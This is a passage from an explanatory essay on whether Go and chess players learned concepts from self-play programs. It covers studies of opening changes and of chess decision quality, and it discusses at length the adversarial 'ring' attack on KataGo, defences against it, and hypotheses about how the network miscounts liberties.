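These gains also do not show that self-play itself made the difference. Bilalić and colleagues cite ratings of about 2000 for the best Go program of the previous generation, almost 4000 for the best human player and above 5000 for AlphaZero. Go professionals were therefore able to learn from a superhuman program for the first time, and they might have learned just as much from an equally strong program trained on human games.

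### Small changes in the openings of Go

After losing 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo in 2017, the world's top Go player, Ke Jie, said that computers had shown people to be "completely wrong" about the game, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. If people had been completely wrong about openings, professionals should have changed theirs drastically once they could study with the programs.

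Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, looked for such a change in 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024. The study classifies each game by its first two moves, after removing differences that come only from rotating or reflecting the board. It then measures how much the mix of openings changed from one period to the next with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

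$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\Vert\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\Vert\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

Here *P* and *Q* are the shares of each opening in the two periods, *M* is their average, and *D* measures how far one set of shares is from another. In bits, the divergence is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no opening in common. If players choose between two openings and the split goes from 60–40 one year to 50–50 the next, the divergence is only about 0.007 bits.

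The divergence jumped in 2018 and then fell back to its pre-AlphaGo level. The third to fifth moves show a similar spike. No new family of openings appeared, and the changes were much smaller than in the early 1930s, when young Japanese professionals tried many radical new openings. Beheim concludes that human openings were already close to those self-taught programs prefer. If so, centuries of human play did not settle on its main openings by historical accident alone, which would support the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least for the broad outline of the opening.

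The study leaves out all games that a program played, so it doesn't directly compare human openings with the programs'. Human openings could also have stayed stable out of habit, or because several first moves are about equally good. The first two moves are also only a coarse description of a Go game. Beheim acknowledges that players have revised many standard sequences based on a program's recommendations, and such changes can leave the first two moves the same. Ke Jie and Beheim may therefore both be right, Ke Jie about the details of play and Beheim about the general shape of openings.

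### Chess players and AlphaZero's ideas

Chess makes it easier to separate what players learned from self-play programs from what they could have learned from any strong program, because players had been training with superhuman engines since the mid-2000s. DeepMind released ten of AlphaZero's games in December 2017 and about 200 more a year later. Players could also use Leela Chess Zero on their own computers from 2018.

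Bilalić and colleagues compared more than 11.6 million moves from elite games between 1985 and 2021 with the choices of Stockfish 16. They followed each year's top 20 players, the top 20 under age 20 and the top 20 over 65. They skipped the first ten moves of every game, which elite players mostly know by heart, so their results depend less on memorised openings than Beheim's do.

The top players' decisions improved gradually over the four decades, with no clear jump after neural network engines arrived. The under-20s improved suddenly around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet spread. The over-65s improved in the mid-2010s, but their improvement began before the new engines were available. In 2020 and 2021, the top players and the under-20s made worse decisions, possibly because of faster games and pandemic disruption.

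Magnus Carlsen, world champion from 2013 to 2023, is the best-known example of AlphaZero's influence. In 2019 he called AlphaZero his hero and said he had become "a very different player in terms of style". From July 2018 to October 2020 he went 125 games without a loss, and he gave up material more often to make his pieces active. By Bilalić and colleagues' measures, however, his moves in 2018 and 2019 were among his best but no better than those from his peak years of 2012 and 2013.

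Carlsen may still have learned something from AlphaZero. Stockfish gives equally good moves the same evaluation, so a player can switch from a quiet move to an equally good sacrifice without any change in measured quality. A new style can also win games by creating problems that opponents handle badly, which a comparison with an engine would not measure. But if AlphaZero's ideas had greatly improved the judgement of elite players, the study should have found some sign of it by 2021. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that there was little left to gain, because the new engines were less than 30 Elo points stronger than the old ones, which already far outclassed people.

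### Copying moves and acquiring concepts

Better moves or a new style are not enough to show that players have acquired a program's concepts. For example, analysts noticed early on that AlphaZero often advances the pawns at the edges of the board. A player who has learned the concept behind this should advance those pawns only when it helps, while someone who is just copying will also advance them when it doesn't.

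Go players copied trusted authorities long before strong programs existed. Beheim describes an opening move that became popular in the late 1980s and early 1990s and had a respectable record of wins. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen criticised it, and it soon vanished from professional play. Many players may have dropped the move simply because of who had criticised it. Players could likewise adopt a program's evaluation of a move without learning the reasons for it.

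An experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues suggests that people may also fail to keep a solution that goes against their instincts. They gave 177 people a planning task on small networks, where each move from one node to another won or lost a known number of points. People tend to dismiss routes that begin with a large loss, even when a bigger gain follows. The participants formed chains of eight, in which each person watched the previous player's route before choosing their own. In half of the chains, the second player was an algorithm that could choose routes with early losses.

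The person right after the algorithm in the chain scored higher, but the advantage soon disappeared further down. People copied routes less faithfully when the routes required early losses, which they disliked. The task resembles a sacrifice in chess, where a player gives up material now for an advantage later. But participants had only 15 seconds to watch a route and 15 to enter their own, nobody explained the algorithm's choices, and they saw each network once. Grandmasters can study a sacrifice for hours and return to the program whenever they like, so they have a much better chance of understanding why it works and remembering it.

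Game records could provide a stronger test of whether professionals have acquired concepts. Researchers could find where each game leaves known and prepared positions, and measure the quality of the moves that follow. Players' advantage over earlier generations should shrink soon after that point if they were only memorising, but persist if they had acquired concepts. Players keep their preparation secret, however, so researchers would have to estimate where it ends, perhaps from a sudden increase in the time spent on each move.

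## Positions where strong Go programs fail

In ordinary positions, a rough substitute for a human concept can work nearly as well as the concept itself, so researchers need unusual positions to tell the two apart. They have found some where the strongest Go programs misjudge whether a large group of stones is alive.

### Life and death in Go

Stones of one colour that touch along the board's lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. The opponent captures a group by filling its last liberty, and the captured stones come off the board. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it even with best play. Most living groups enclose two separate empty points, called eyes, which the opponent would have to fill at the same time. A group without two eyes can still survive by capturing some of the stones around it. If two opposing groups are trapped against each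 other and neither has two eyes, the players race to fill each other's liberties, and the group with more liberties usually wins.

### The ring attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This program, the adversary, learned by playing against fixed copies of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. Its training took about 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's. The adversary usually wins like this:

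1. It builds a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside.
4. KataGo could still save the ring, for example by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere and loses the whole ring.

For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

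| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than any human player at 4,096 simulations per move, and ten million simulations take over an hour per move on a fast home computer. The last two rows are based on so few games that the difference between them could be due to chance.

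The adversary ranked at about novice level on a public Go server, and a novice on the team beat it. People can also easily see the danger to the ring. In one game they analysed, the researchers thought someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving move.

Other programs have the same weakness. Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a novice-level player should win no games against either program. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against the top KataGo-based program on the server. Pelrine also beat that program after giving it nine extra stones at the start. *Go has been un-solved*, an online essay about the attack, compares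 Pelrine's level to an international master's in chess. Pelrine's wins are one of the clearest cases of a person learning a strategy that a program discovered and applying it in new games.

### Mistakes that search corrects

Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games that KataGo, using 1,600 simulations per move, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win. With 500,000 simulations, it chose a winning move in eight of them. They also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations, but in those it still chose a losing move after a billion.

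A likely reason is that search corrects the mistake only when it reaches or nearly reaches the capture. A simulation that stops earlier relies on the network's evaluation, which is still wrong. The adversary seems to have learned to exploit this. In its wins against KataGo with ten million simulations, the decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the ring could be captured, compared with 6.4 moves in the games with 1,600 simulations.

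### Counting liberties twice

Wu, who created KataGo, suggests an explanation in the comments on the same essay, under its later title *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network passes information between neighbouring points, one layer at a time. It could count a group's liberties by adding them up from stone to stone. For counts that travel in one direction, a simplified version of this method is

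$$m_i^{(t)} = \ell_i + m_{i-1}^{(t-1)}$$

Here *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* is the number of liberties next to stone *i*, and *m<sub>i</sub>*<sup>(*t*)</sup> is the running count at that stone after *t* steps, starting from zero. Suppose 20 stones have five liberties in all, each next to only one stone. If the stones form a line, the count at the far end reaches 5 after 20 steps and stays there. If they form a ring, the count reaches 5 after 20 steps and 10 after 40, because it goes around again and includes the same liberties twice. The ring would then seem to have twice its actual liberties and look safe in a capturing race it is about to lose.

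To avoid counting the same stones more than once, the network would have to keep track of which ones it had already counted, which takes more of its capacity. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games, so training would hardly penalise a network for not keeping track. He is more than 70 per cent confident that this explanation is broadly right, but says he has no direct evidence that the network counts this way.

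There is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error. Wu reports that breaking the ring usually corrects KataGo's evaluation, even when the inner group stays surrounded. Wang and colleagues built pairs of positions that differ by a stone or two, so that the ring is closed in one and broken in the other. The best move and the safety of every group are the same in both, but many versions of KataGo evaluate the two very differently.

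The researchers also compared the network's activations within each pair of positions. In layer 26 of about 40, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. The same channels differed between the original network and a later one that had trained on ring positions. When the ring was already broken in both positions, the difference disappeared. This is the most detailed published study of the failure inside the network, but the researchers didn't change these channels to see whether the evaluation would improve. They caution that the error may begin in earlier layers. A separate group tried to work out how a Go network counts liberties but made little progress.

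Wu's explanation, double counting, probably doesn't account for all of the network's trouble with large groups. KataGo's input already includes some liberty counts from hand-written code, so the network doesn't depend entirely on its own counts. Partway through training, the adversary was also beating KataGo's network without search by a different method, in which KataGo filled one of the last two liberties of a large group, and most of those groups were not rings.

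### Defences against the attack

From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. KataGo soon learned to beat the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of its games against KataGo's May 2023 network.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. In one, they trained KataGo and the adversary against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's local filters with a vision transformer trained from scratch by self-play. They then trained a new adversary against each defended program.

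| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rising figures for KataGo don't mean it was getting worse, because each network faced a different adversary. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work, notes that new attacks took more computing power to find than attacks on an undefended KataGo. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how KataGo's 2025 and 2026 networks would fare.

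All the attacks in the table use a ring. The rings differ in size, location and the shape of the group inside, but a person who can defend against one can defend against nearly all of them. KataGo's training didn't generalize this well. After each round, it won most games against the adversary it had just trained on, then lost to new variations of the attack. Leela Zero similarly has separate mechanisms for ladders in different directions.

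The transformer's failure is evidence against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on local filters. However, the transformer had far less training than KataGo, and a larger one might do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistakes. This fits Wu's point that large rings are rare.

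Researchers also found an attack that does not use a ring of stones. The adversary gets KataGo to give up two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repeating positions stops KataGo from recapturing. The adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 simulations, but was much less effective against deeper search. KataGo's input marks the moves that this rule forbids, so KataGo had the information it needed.

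### Adding pointless moves

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) altered positions directly instead of training an opponent. They added moves that make no real difference to a position and searched for cases where the program then makes a mistake that even a beginner can see. Amateur players checked the examples and agreed that the program's move was clearly inferior in 90 per cent of them.

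If a program had the relevant human concepts and applied them reliably, adding pointless moves shouldn't affect its choice. Such moves do cause errors, but Wang and colleagues describe this as a result for KataGo with little search, around 50 simulations per move. The network's input also includes recent moves, so an added move makes it look as if the program has just chosen to play badly, which would almost never happen in training. Some of the errors may therefore come from the strange move history rather than the stones on the board. The ring attack avoids this problem because KataGo chooses all its own moves.

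### A local rule or an illusion

The ring failure can be interpreted in two ways. KataGo may never have had the concept of a living group, only a local rule that gives the same answers in normal play. Or it may have the concept but sometimes compute it wrongly, much as people who know what length is can see two equal lines as unequal in an optical illusion.

Probes on ordinary games cannot show whether these failures come from a local rule or a faulty calculation, because a local rule would also let a probe predict which groups are alive. ELF OpenGo's activations, for example, predict the word *eye* in reviewers' comments fairly well, yet the program misjudges rings. The effect of breaking the ring doesn't settle the question, since both explanations could produce failures only on closed rings. The positions that search corrects don't settle it either, because search can find a capture by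 following the rules without any concept of a living group.

Testing whether corrections spread to new cases is more informative. If KataGo had the general concept and made one mistake in applying it to rings, training on some rings should largely fix the others. Tseng and colleagues' results favour the local rule, because new variations kept beating KataGo. But they trained each adversary to find the remaining weaknesses, so the adversaries' win rates exaggerate how often KataGo would misjudge a typical ring. A fairer test would use a varied set of rings that neither KataGo nor an adversary had trained on.

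Another test would keep the ring's shape but vary its liberties, so that it wins the race in some positions and loses in others. If the network counts liberties twice, its evaluation should change with their number, but at the wrong point. If its rule is only that large connected groups are safe, the number should hardly matter. Nobody appears to have published this test for KataGo. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) describes a similar one for a language model that plays Go. In each pair of positions, the same move leaves a group with exactly one liberty in one position but not in the other. The model judged both positions correctly in only 14.6 per cent of pairs. In 58.1 per cent, it said the move left a group with exactly one liberty in both positions. It seems to respond to signs that a group is short of liberties without reliably counting them.

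Researchers could also train a probe on ordinary positions to predict which groups are alive, then apply it to rings at every layer of KataGo. If the probe found the right answer in an early layer but later layers overrode it, as happens in some chess puzzles, KataGo would have the concept but fail to use it. They could separately copy the values of the unusual channels in layer 26 from a broken ring to a closed one. If that corrected the evaluation, the fault would probably lie in a small part of an otherwise sound calculation. Neither experiment appears to have been published.

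### What the failure means for natural abstractions

*Go has been un-solved* counts the failure against the natural abstraction hypothesis, because liberties and living groups are among the most basic concepts in Go. It suggests that one or two faults that training could fix would matter much less than an endless supply of new ones. Tseng and colleagues' results fall in between. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, but training on some variations didn't protect against the rest.

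One commenter argued that learners should move from near misses toward natural concepts, whereas KataGo seems to have settled on a near miss for liberties. Wu replied that there may be two simple concepts: the set of empty points next to a group, which is simpler to define, and a running total from stone to stone, which is simpler to compute. The two almost always agree in normal play. If Wu is right, which concept is natural depends partly on the learner, as the late learning of ladders also suggests.

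Amateurs judge large rings correctly even though they rarely encounter them. Wu says that a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years. This weakens one possible defense of the hypothesis, that KataGo failed because it had hardly ever encountered large rings. People learn what a liberty is from the rules before their first game, and can apply the definition to a group of any shape. A self-play network has to use the results of its games to work out which groups are safe, and a rule that fails only on rings seldom leads to a loss. KataGo failed even with more help than most such networks had. Its designers gave it liberty counts and trained it to predict who would own each point.
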